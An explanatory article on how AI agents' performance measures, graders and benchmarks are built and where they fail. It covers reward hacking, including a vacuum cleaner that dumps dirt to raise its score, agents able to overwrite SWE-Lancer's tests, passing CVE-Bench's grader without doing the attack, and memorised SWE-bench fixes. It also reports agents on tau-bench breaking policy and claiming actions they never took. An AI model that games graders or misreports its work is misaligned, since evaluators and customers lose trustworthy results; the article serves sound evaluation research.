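# Performance measures for AI agents: how success is defined, judged and sometimes faked

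## What is a performance measure?

A performance measure is the standard an outside observer uses to judge how well an agent has done. In artificial intelligence, an agent is any system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Today "agent" usually means a language model that uses software tools over many steps, for instance to repair a program, search the web or book a flight. Developers use performance measures to compare agents, to decide whether a new version improves on the old one, and often to guide training. Good measures are harder to write than most people expect, and a flawed one can distort both the comparisons and the training.

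Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on that environment through effectors (later editions have "actuators"). A person has eyes and ears for sensors, and hands and a mouth for effectors; a robot has cameras and motors. A percept is what the sensors deliver at a given moment, and the percept sequence is the complete history of percepts. One can describe any agent from the outside by listing which action it takes after each possible percept sequence.

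The percepts of a language-model agent are mostly text, such as the user's request, the contents of a file or the error message from a command. Its actions are messages to the user and commands that a computer executes. Its environment is whatever those commands can reach, which might be a folder of code, an airline's booking database or the open web. Russell and Norvig offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysis, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They apply it even to a clock, which has no percepts and only moves its hands.

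An agent should do the right thing, which as a first approximation is whatever makes it most successful. Russell and Norvig use the term "performance measure" for the criteria that determine how successful an agent is. No single measure suits all agents, but in their account, outside observers always set the standard of success for an environment and apply it to the agent. Russell and Norvig don't ask the agent to judge its own performance, because some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves. They also want the observers to measure performance over the long run.

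The book has gone through several editions (1995, 2002, 2009 and 2020, according to Norvig's website), and the wording has become more precise. In the third edition of *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (2009) specify that a performance measure evaluates the sequence of states the environment goes through, not the states of the agent. A cleaning robot scores well if the floor is clean, but earns nothing for a record in its memory that the floor is clean.

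### Rationality and expected success

Russell and Norvig use the performance measure to define a rational agent. For each possible percept sequence, an ideal rational agent takes the action with the highest expected score on the measure, given the evidence in that sequence and any knowledge its designer built in. What is rational at a given moment therefore depends on the measure, the percepts so far, the agent's knowledge of the environment, and the actions available to it.

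The chapter uses a story to explain why the word "expected" matters here. A man sees an old friend across the Champs Elysées. There is no traffic and he has nothing else to do, so he starts to cross. A cargo door falls off an airliner at 33,000 feet and crushes him. His decision to cross was still rational, because most such crossings succeed and he could perceive no sign of the falling door. If rationality required choosing the action that turns out best in hindsight, no designer could build a rational agent.

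Suppose meeting the friend is worth 10 points and dying loses 1,000,000. If the chance of being killed by a falling door is one in a billion, the expected loss from doors is a thousandth of a point, and crossing has an expected score of about 9.999. If the road is busy and the man steps out without looking, with a one in a thousand chance that a truck kills him, the expected score drops to about minus 990. The absence of a truck from his percepts doesn't excuse him, because he could have looked with little effort. Russell and Norvig count this kind of information gathering as an important part of rationality.

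An agent can therefore score well on a performance measure without being more rational. A pedestrian with a radar for falling doors would be more successful than the man in the story, and would rank higher on a measure of actual outcomes, but he would be no more rational. A poor score in one run may also reflect bad luck. Because the scores are based on what happened, an observer has to infer from them how good the agent's choices were, usually over many runs.

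Whether an agent is rational also depends on the performance measure. Russell and Norvig's 2009 edition describes a toy world of two squares, either of which may be dirty, and a vacuum cleaner that sucks if its current square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. If the measure awards one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean, this program is rational because no other agent has a higher expected score. If the measure also subtracts one point for every movement, the program is irrational. Once both squares are clean, the machine keeps moving between them and nets one point per step, while a machine that stood still would get two. Over the whole run, that is roughly 1,000 points compared with 2,000.

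### Reward, goals and benchmarks

People often use "performance measure" interchangeably with three other terms, and much confusion about agents starts there.

A reward is a number that a training process feeds back to an agent in response to its behaviour, while the performance measure is the standard behind that feedback. Training alters the agent so that it collects more reward. In the 2009 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, a component called the critic compares events with a fixed performance standard and passes feedback to the part of the system that learns. The critic is necessary because percepts alone don't show whether the agent is doing well. A chess program may receive the percept that it has checkmated its opponent, but nothing in the percept marks this as a good thing. An automated taxi that throws its passengers about will receive no tips, but only the external standard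 makes the missing tips count as a penalty. Russell and Norvig want the standard to sit outside the agent so that the agent cannot modify it to fit its own behaviour.

An agent's reward and its performance measure can differ widely. Designers sometimes reward incremental progress to get learning started, even though the performance measure doesn't count it. A company could train a cleaning robot with a reward for each piece of dirt it picks up, then judge it by how clean the floor is. Many agents, such as a clock, have a performance measure but no reward because they were never trained.

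A performance measure is also different from the agent's own goals. The National University of Singapore's *Solutions for Tutorial 1*, written for a course that uses the textbook, explains that an outside observer uses a performance measure to evaluate how successful the agent is, while the agent itself uses a utility function (a numerical ranking of states by desirability) to choose what to do. There is always a performance measure, but an agent may have no explicit utility function. The two-square vacuum cleaner's program, for example, contains a rule about dirt but no representation of a clean floor as desirable.

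Russell and Norvig made this point in 1995. They left the performance measure out of their skeleton agent program because observers apply it from outside and an agent can often score well without explicit knowledge of it. Their labels somewhat obscured this. Their checklist for describing an agent, PAGE (percepts, actions, goals, environment), put the performance measure under "goals", and a footnote had to explain that the agent need not represent these goals internally. By 2009 the checklist had become PEAS (performance, environment, actuators, sensors). *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, a set of study notes on a later edition, adds that the measure comes from the machine's designer and that the machine may or may not represent it explicitly.

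If an agent has a utility function, the 2009 edition treats that function as essentially an internal copy of the performance measure. An agent that maximises its utility is then rational by the external measure, provided that the two agree. One can check whether they agree in a hand-written program by reading the code, but this is mostly impossible for a language model, because nobody wrote its goals down as a function. A high score shows that the agent's behaviour satisfied the measure when it was scored, but not what, if anything, the agent was aiming at.

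A benchmark is a set of tasks with a grader, which is the program, person or model that turns a finished run into a score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, defines the parts. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. The transcript, or trajectory, is the complete record of a trial, and the outcome is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The performance measure here might be "the customer has the right reservation", and the grader might be a database query that looks for that reservation. The benchmark would be a few hundred such tasks. Anthropic also notes that a test of "an agent" tests a model together with its harness, the software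 that passes it inputs and carries out its tool calls.

The 1995 chapter already contains a small benchmark, a loop that gives each agent its percept, collects its action, updates the environment and then calls a scoring function. Russell and Norvig give two warnings about it that still apply. A programmer who writes both the simulator and the agent will be tempted to let the agent read the simulator's internal state, but the agent must work from its percepts alone. They also warn that a score in one environment is of little use. A chess program built to beat one particular opponent can exploit that opponent's weaknesses and still play badly against everyone else. Strictly, the evaluation needs a generator that draws environments from a whole class, each with some likelihood, so that it can measure the agent's average performance over the class. The tasks in a benchmark can therefore be seen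 as a sample from such a class, and the score as an estimate of that average.

A grader's result can also conflict with the measure it implements. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, one of its models, found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem from τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. The grader marked the run as a failure, although by Anthropic's account the customer got a better solution than the expected one. Whether the run was a success seems to depend on whose measure one applies, and an airline might well call it a failure too.

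### The vacuum cleaner that brings in dirt

The best-known warning about performance measures is in another footnote in the same 1995 chapter. Russell and Norvig had proposed the amount of dirt cleaned up in an eight-hour shift as a plausible measure for a cleaning agent. In the footnote, they warn that when you set such a measure, you "often get what you ask for". Some clever agent is bound to bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score. It would be better to measure how clean the floor is, but that is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt.

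An example with invented numbers shows the size of the problem. A floor has 100 squares, and each kilogram of dirt on it makes 8 of them dirty. Dirt arrives steadily at 0.25 kg an hour, or 2 kg over an eight-hour shift. At the end of each hour, an inspector counts the clean squares, and immediately afterwards the machine removes some dirt.

The honest cleaner removes each hour's 0.25 kg of dirt as it arrives. At every count 2 squares are dirty and 98 are clean, and the machine removes 2 kg over the shift. The importing cleaner carries in 10 kg before work starts and then removes 1.5 kg an hour, for a total of 12 kg. Its floor has 10.25 kg of dirt at the first count and 1.25 kg less at each count after that, reaching 1.5 kg at the eighth. The average is 5.875 kg, or 47 dirty squares and 53 clean ones.

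| | Honest cleaner | Importing cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt carried in | 0 kg | 10 kg |
| Dirt removed | 2 kg | 12 kg |
| Average clean squares at the hourly count | 98 | 53 |
| Dirt on the floor after the shift | 0 kg | 0 kg |

The cleaner that brings in dirt removes six times as much as the one that doesn't, but it scores far lower on clean floor per hour. An inspector who looked only at the floor after the shift could not tell the two apart. Subtracting the imported dirt from the total would not distinguish them either, because both machines would then score 2 kg.

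The example illustrates three terms. The intended objective is the outcome that the people who set the task want, here a clean floor. A proxy is a quantity that they measure because the intended objective is hard to measure, here the weight of dirt removed. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is getting a high score in a way that the designer did not intend, in training or in evaluation. A proxy can be a reasonable choice. If no machine in the building gamed the measure, the weight of dirt removed would be a good guide to the state of the floor.

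In the 2009 edition, the machine cleans up the dirt, dumps it back on the floor and cleans it up again, instead of carrying dirt in from outside. The agent that does this is now a rational one, where before it was "some clever agent". This is more uncomfortable because a rational agent maximises its measure by definition. If dumping dirt raises the score and the agent can do it, rationality requires it, so the fault lies with whoever chose the measure.

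An exercise at the end of the 1995 chapter scores a vacuum cleaner by much the same proxy. The agent earns 100 points for each piece of dirt it vacuums up, loses 1 point for each action, and loses 1,000 if it switches itself off away from its home square. The measure does no harm there because the agent has only five actions (go forward, turn right, turn left, suck, switch off), and none of them puts dirt on the floor. A designer who gave the agent a way to empty its bag would have to change the scoring too.

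The trouble doesn't require a clever agent either. In an exercise from the 2009 edition, the two-square machine's suction goes wrong a quarter of the time, leaving a dirty square dirty or depositing dirt on a clean one. Suppose someone scored this machine by the number of times it removed dirt. A program that never moved and sucked at every step would find its square dirty a quarter of the time and clean it on three quarters of those occasions, making about 187 removals in 1,000 steps. The sensible program, which sucks only where there is dirt, would make two at most.

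## How are the criteria of success chosen?

Later editions of Russell and Norvig's textbook draw a general rule from the vacuum cleaner story. According to the study notes *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, designers should base a performance measure on what they want to achieve in the environment, not on how they think the agent should behave. The weight of dirt removed measures behaviour, because it rewards the machine for sucking up dirt rather than for a clean floor.

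A measure of behaviour can reward an agent for useless activity, as when the machine removes the same dirt twice. It also builds in the designer's guess about the best method, so an agent that finds a better one gets no credit. For example, if a building's owner scored cleaning robots by the distance they covered, a robot that kept the dirt out at the door would score lowest.

People often care how an agent gets its result as well as what the result is. A booking agent might cancel the right reservation without checking who is asking. A research agent might take correct figures from a database it had no permission to open. In both cases the agent achieves the desired result, but whoever deployed it would still object and might face a lawsuit.

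The rule can handle permissions if the measure covers the whole history of the environment, as Russell and Norvig's does, and not only its final state. A booking agent's environment includes a record of whether the customer has logged in, so "no reservation changed while the customer was unverified" is a condition on the environment's states. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) formalises this idea by splitting the environment at each step into a database and a session, which holds information such as the customer's login status. An auditor can then compare every change to the database with what the session allowed at that moment.

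Safety procedures are harder to score by outcomes. A pilot who skips the pre-flight checklist and lands normally has produced a sequence of states that any airline would be happy with, but skipping the checklist made a crash more likely. If skipping it adds a one in 10,000 chance of a crash to each flight, a test of 500 flights has about a 95% chance of containing no crash. The airline therefore has to score the behaviour itself, which works only if the airline is right about which behaviour is safe. The same seems true of an agent that deletes files without first making a backup.

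### Databases, unit tests and rubrics

τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop, follows the textbook rule closely. A language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy and a set of tools that read and change a database. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the final database with a reference, as Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*. If the customer wanted to move a flight from Tuesday to Wednesday, the reference contains the Wednesday booking and is otherwise unchanged. The agent can ask its questions in any order and look up whatever it likes. For some tasks the grader also searches the agent's messages for required text.

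Comparing the final database with a reference misses most of what the agent told the customer. If an agent makes the correct change but quotes the wrong refund, the database still matches. The comparison also goes wrong when several end states are acceptable but the reference contains only one, which is arguably what happened when Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy.

SWE-bench uses unit tests, small programs that check whether a piece of code does what it should. Each task comes from a resolved issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. The grader applies the agent's change and runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the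 old code and passes after a correct fix. The second passes both before and after a correct fix, so it detects changes that break something else. The agent succeeds only if all the tests in both sets pass.

Unit tests miss whatever their writers didn't think to test. They also don't measure whether other programmers can read and maintain the code, which matters a good deal to the people who have to work with it.

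Many tasks have neither a reference state nor a test. There is no single correct legal brief or nursing plan, for example. Benchmark designers often handle such tasks by writing a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks against the finished work. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* describes a large example, a set of biology research tasks with free-response answers and 19,020 rubric criteria. A rubric can cover things a database comparison can't, such as whether an argument is sound. But work can meet every criterion and still be poor in a way the rubric's author didn't list.

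GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, also has detailed rubrics, which the task writers produced to make grading more consistent (OpenAI, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, 2025). But its headline score comes from experienced professionals, who compared an AI system's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). The score is the share of tasks on which the AI's work wins or ties. The professionals often took structure, style, format and relevance into account, so the comparison could pick up qualities that nobody had written down. Each comparison took over an hour. A win or tie shows only that the AI's work was at least as good as one expert's, on a task whose prompt supplied all the context. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real jobs, finding out what the task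 is often takes effort.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, reuses the GDPval tasks with a language model as the judge. Only the judge receives the rubric, because a system that could read the criteria could tailor its work to them. SWE-bench hides its tests for the same reason.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced LifeVal, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as finding a kindergarten after a move or planning meals for a parent with diabetes. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, OpenAI surveyed around 4,000 people about the help they wanted. About 100 ChatGPT users then wrote tasks, the personal context they would give the model, and rubrics for judging the result. They had to show they knew what a right answer looked like. Someone proposing a financial-planning task, for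 instance, needed several years' experience working with a financial adviser. GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

Asking users for the criteria seems better than guessing what they want, but a hundred people can't represent everyone. One parent's kindergarten rubric might emphasize cost and distance and leave out what another family cares about most. Outsiders also can't easily check the results, because OpenAI has not released the full task set, the scoring code or any error ranges, as IT之家, a Chinese technology site, points out in *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*. OpenAI says in its announcement, which ETV Bharat reproduces in *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026), that it has spent a year using LifeVal to "measure and improve" its models. Using a test to guide development makes its scores a less reliable indication of how the models perform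 on other tasks.

### Outcome validity and task validity

Readers of a benchmark score usually want to know whether the agent has some ability. Inferring the ability from the score requires two assumptions, which *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls outcome validity and task validity. Outcome validity means that the grader gives a pass if, and only if, the agent did the task. Task validity means that an agent can do the task if, and only if, it has the ability under test.

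Because each condition runs in both directions, a failure can push the score up or down. Zhu and colleagues report examples of every combination.

| | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome validity fails** | KernelBench (code for graphics chips) varied the values in its test inputs but not their shapes, which overstated correctness by about 31 percentage points | OSWorld (computer use) relied on details of web pages that later changed, which understated one agent's score on browser tasks by 28 points |
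| **Task validity fails** | SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) let agents overwrite the test files, so an agent could score 100% without solving anything | WebArena (web browsing) used sites with rate limits that stopped agents from finishing |

In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, reads the policy and refuses, so the correct final database is the same as the original. An agent that returns only empty messages also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes all these tasks and scores 38%. An agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, scored 35%.

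Zhu and colleagues introduce this as a failure of task validity, since the empty agent knows nothing about airline tickets, but their detailed assessment lists it as violating the checks for outcome validity. Both descriptions seem partly right. The database is correct, but a customer who asks for help and gets no reply has not been served. Either way, a reader who saw only the 35% would not have known that doing nothing scored higher. Zhu and colleagues therefore want benchmark developers to publish the scores of simple baselines.

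The Agentic Benchmark Checklist draws on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and its creators' own experience. Its checks on task validity require a developer to confirm, among other things, that every task starts from a clean environment and that the agent cannot reach the answers. The checklist also suggests writing an automatic solver to prove that the tasks are possible. The outcome checks depend on the type of grader. For a database comparison, the reference should include every acceptable end state, and the grader should also inspect the parts of the environment that the agent had no reason to touch. A third group of checks covers reporting.

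Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. These counts don't measure how wrong the scores were. For WebArena, they estimate an overstatement of 1.4% to 5.2%. On SWE-Lancer, a cheating agent could have scored 100%, but no agent on the leaderboard did. They chose the ten from benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that had won conference awards, so the sample was not random, but these are also the benchmarks whose scores people are most likely to quote.

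The authors also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. In one type of attack, the attacker makes the site's database pause whenever a guess about its contents is right, then times the replies. The grader checked the database log for the pause command, SLEEP. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query, even if the command never ran, and this inflated measured performance by 32.5%. The grader's author presumably chose the command because it is a sign of the attack, but writing it is much easier than carrying out the attack.

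### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

Even a careful review of a benchmark can miss many faults. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then reported scores on it in most major model releases. In February 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, which covered 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of them.

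In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. In one task, the programmer has to make a diagram tool show Python type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a programmer who solves the problem but gives the function another name fails with an import error. These tests break the textbook rule, since they check for the original programmer's method instead of the result. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description never mentioned. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover all three faults that the original code change repaired.

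The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, which are more likely than average to be faulty. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. If those were the only faulty ones, a model with no inside knowledge could score at most about 84%, and the best reported score at the time was 80.9%. Most of the tasks that the best-scoring model still failed may therefore have been faulty.

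Some models had inside knowledge of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the issue doesn't specify, and the model's written reasoning includes it as a detail from the project's release notes. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. This violates task validity, because a model can pass from memory without the skill the task is supposed to test. Earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues also found that agents could pass the tests with an incorrect fix on 5.2% of the Verified tasks.

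OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated these and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the total). Separately, engineers, five to a task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

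An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Much of the gap between this range and OpenAI's figures is probably due to different definitions. OpenAI also counted tasks that are solvable but whose tests are so lax that an incomplete fix passes. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review. Without these tasks, OpenAI's two figures fall to roughly 25% and 23%, close to the top of the independent range.

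The top score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken and only 70% are sound, the best model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. Lax tests would explain some of these passes. Copying may explain others, since The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that models took solutions from the projects' version history.

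### Correct results, broken procedure

A benchmark could have a perfect grader for end states and still pass agents that no company would want to employ. Cao and colleagues use the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the correct final state through a violation of procedure. To find out how common this is, they ran three models on τ-bench, four times per task. For each run, a language model acting as judge answered six yes-or-no questions:

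- Did the agent's actions follow the company's policy?
- Did it describe the policy accurately?
- Did its claims about what it had done match its actions?
- Did it report data from the system accurately?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

A run counted as a clean success only if it passed τ-bench's own grader and all six answers were yes.

| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
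|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, reported success | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Retail, clean success | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Airline, reported success | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Airline, clean success | 44% | 30% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on reported success but lower on clean success, so a shop choosing between them by the usual score would have picked Mistral, which broke more rules.

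"Corrupt" is a broad label here, so these figures shouldn't be read as the rate at which agents ignore permissions. In the airline runs, actions against policy made up only 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model. Most of the rest were false statements. Mistral got refund sums wrong and invented flight details. GPT-5 repeatedly told customers it would do something and then didn't. An airline would want to know about all of these failures, but misquoting a refund is a different kind of failure from issuing one without authority.

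The judge seems to have been fairly accurate when it flagged violations. The paper's manual review of all 131 corrupt airline successes confirmed 94% to 95% of them, though that check can't reveal violations the judge missed. The judge was also GPT-5, one of the three models being evaluated, which is a reason for some caution about GPT-5's lead. A few of the successes were artifacts of the benchmark, in which the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, before the agent could carry it out.

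### Combining several criteria

When there is more than one criterion, someone has to decide how to combine them. Cao and colleagues score task success and each of the six answers as either 1 or 0, then multiply all seven to get the run's score. Every criterion is therefore a hard constraint, because a single 0 makes the whole score 0. The usual alternative is a weighted sum, in which the designer multiplies each criterion by a weight and adds up the results, so strength on one criterion makes up for weakness on another.

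The choice of criteria can decide which agent ranks higher. If agent A completes 90% of its tasks and follows the rules in 60% of them, while agent B completes 70% and follows the rules in 95%, then A ranks higher on task completion and B ranks higher on rule-following.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% weight on completion, 20% on rules | 84 | 75 | A |
| 50% weight on each | 75 | 82.5 | B |
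| Share of runs that do both | 50 to 60 | 65 to 70 | B |

The winner changes when the weight on completion falls below about 64%, and the designer cannot determine from the data whether the weight should be above or below that threshold. The last row is a range because the result depends on how often the two kinds of failure occur in the same run. Agent B still wins that row because A's best possible result is lower than B's worst.

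A large penalty in a weighted sum does not rule out a behavior, because enough points elsewhere can outweigh it. Designers who want to forbid a behavior entirely have to write a hard constraint. In the 1995 vacuum-cleaner exercise, a dozen extra pieces of dirt at 100 points each would outweigh the 1,000-point penalty for switching off away from home. If the dirt lay far enough away, a rational machine would collect it and switch off there.

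Cao and colleagues acknowledge that hard constraints also have a drawback. Because their score is a product, a small misstatement disqualifies an agent just as an unauthorised payment does. Sediqin and colleagues call a check inside a grader a "gate" if failing it forces the score to zero, and they sort gates by what they protect. Critical gates protect the work itself, process gates protect a rule about method, and administrative gates protect only the packaging. Without such a distinction, an agent that saves a correct answer under the wrong file name scores zero, just like an agent with no answer.

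Someone also has to choose the weights, and people disagree about them. In a study of chatbot replies, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rate possible criteria from −10 to 10, with negative numbers for things a reply should avoid. Participants could add their own criteria, but nobody else saw or rated those. A study like this can show what people think of a given list, but it is less helpful with a criterion that only one person thought of, even a good one.

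Partial credit gives a run a score between 0 and 1. It separates an agent that nearly finished from one that never started, which is useful on hard tasks where almost every run fails. It works best when a partly finished job is still useful to the person who asked for it. If an agent moving a passenger to a later flight cancels the old booking but fails to make the new one, it has completed half the steps but left the passenger worse off than if it had done nothing.

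Cost is often the last criterion added to the comparison. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* proposes looking at the cost per successful task rather than per attempt. *Joules-to-GDP* applies the same principle by charging for every attempt and crediting value only for a win or a tie. Suppose one agent costs $1.00 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while another costs $0.30 and succeeds 40% of the time. Dividing cost by success rate gives $1.25 and $0.75 per success, so the second agent looks better.

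That calculation assumes that failures are free. If a person has to redo each failed task at a cost of $5, the average cost per task is $2.00 with the first agent and $3.30 with the second. The cheaper agent comes out ahead only if a repair costs less than $1.75. Someone also has to spend time finding the failures. OpenAI reported that models did GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts, but noted that these figures left out human oversight and the work of putting the results to use. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also modelled an expert who reviews the model's output, tries again if it isn't good enough, and does the job unaided if retrying fails. Under that assumption, the models could still save time and money.

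## What do precision and recall say about an agent's work?

A success rate suits a task with one result that is either right or wrong. Many agents instead return a list, such as the files that contain bugs or the companies that meet an investor's criteria. The list can include wrong items and omit correct ones. Precision is the share of reported items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the agent reported. Both measures come from document retrieval, where researchers used them to evaluate search results.

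Suppose a company has 1,000 files of code, 20 of which contain a bug. Agent A flags 100 files, and 18 of them have bugs. Agent B flags 10 files, and 9 of them have bugs. A flag on a buggy file is a true positive (TP), and a flag on a clean file is a false positive (FP). A buggy file the agent doesn't flag is a false negative (FN), and a clean file it doesn't flag is a true negative (TN).

| | Formula | Agent A | Agent B |
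|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | | 18 | 9 |
| False positives | | 82 | 1 |
| False negatives | | 2 | 11 |
| True negatives | | 898 | 979 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all files | 91.6% | 98.8% |

Accuracy is a poor guide here. An agent that flags nothing is right about all 980 clean files, so its accuracy is 98%, higher than agent A's, even though A found 18 bugs. If the company added 9,000 clean files and A flagged none of them, A's accuracy would rise to 99.2%, but its precision and recall would stay the same because neither formula includes true negatives.

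An agent can easily score well on either measure alone. An agent that flags all 1,000 files has perfect recall but a precision of 0.02. If it flags only the one file it is surest about, it will probably have perfect precision but a recall of 0.05. Evaluators therefore usually report both measures or combine them into one number.

### The relative cost of the two errors

The usual combination is the F score, which C. J. van Rijsbergen derived in 1979 for a user who cares β times as much about recall as about precision:

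F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, this is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. The agent that flags everything has an F1 of only 0.04, although the ordinary average of its precision and recall is 0.51.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| F2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
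| F3 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

F1 prefers B, F2 ties the two agents and F3 prefers A. Choosing β means choosing how bad a missed bug is compared with a false alarm. One can see this by rewriting the score in terms of counts:

F_β = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP)

In the denominator, a missed bug counts β² times as much as a false alarm, which is 4 times in F2 and 9 times in F3. These weights can't be read exactly as relative costs. Agent A finds 9 more bugs than B but raises 81 more false alarms, so A is cheaper if a missed bug costs more than 9 false alarms. F2 scores the two agents equally, even though its weight is only 4, because finding a bug both removes a miss and adds a true positive. A company that knows what its errors cost would do better to add up the costs directly.

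Suppose an engineer needs 15 minutes to dismiss a false alarm. A's extra false alarms would then take about 20 hours to dismiss, or two and a quarter hours for each extra bug A finds. That time is well spent if the bugs would let an intruder into the company's database, but if they are misaligned buttons, B is probably the better choice.

The calculation changes when one person runs the agent and another reads its reports. Maintainers of open-source software, for example, receive bug and vulnerability reports from strangers. If a stranger used agent A, the maintainer would waste 68 minutes reading false reports for each real bug, compared with less than two minutes for agent B. The sender does none of this reading and may hope for a reward, so they have reason to favour recall. A maintainer who gets tired of false reports and stops reading what strangers send will also miss the real bugs.

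Precision is also easier to measure than recall in real code. Someone can check every flag, but nobody knows how many bugs a large program contains. Evaluators have to plant bugs or rely on ones that people found later, so the recall they report covers only those bugs. If the agent finds a real bug that isn't among them, a careless grader will count it as a false positive.

### When correct items are rare

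Agent A flags 90% of the buggy files and about 8.4% of the clean ones. Its precision is low mainly because there are 49 clean files for every buggy one. If b is the share of files with bugs (the base rate), r is recall and f is the share of clean files that the agent flags, then:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The next table keeps r and f fixed for both agents and changes only the number of bugs.

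| Buggy files per 1,000 | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.47 |

When only 2 files in 1,000 have bugs, about 98% of A's flags are false, as are slightly more than half of B's. A benchmark can hide this problem. If its designer used equal numbers of buggy and clean files, A would have a precision of 0.91 on the benchmark and 0.18 on the company's code. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the base rate. The same arithmetic applies to detectors of reward hacking, which must also trade missed cases against false accusations.

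### Agents that compile lists

Search agents have a similar problem when a user wants every item that meets some condition. In *WideSearch*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 200 such questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and asked for the answers as tables. One question asks for every Taylor Swift concert between January 2010 and May 2025, with the date, name, country, city and venue. The reference answer has 533 rows.

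The grader matches the agent's rows to the reference rows by a key column, here the date, and then compares the cells. It calculates F1 over individual cells and again over whole rows, where one wrong cell makes the whole row wrong. The strictest measure, the success rate, counts a table as a success only if it matches the reference completely.

The best success rate was 5.1%, from a system in which several copies of OpenAI's o3 model shared the work. Its F1 was 37.8% on rows and 57.3% on cells. In a small test of 20 questions, people working alone with any tools they liked produced a perfect table 20% of the time and had an F1 of 82.4% on cells.

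The measures differ mostly because the tables are so large. The English answers average 939 cells. If each cell independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, a table that size would be perfect only 39% of the time. At 99% per cell, it would almost never be perfect. Real errors tend to cluster, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a success rate near zero doesn't mean the tables were useless. Someone choosing a master's programme could still use a table with a few gaps, though an auditor might not be able to.

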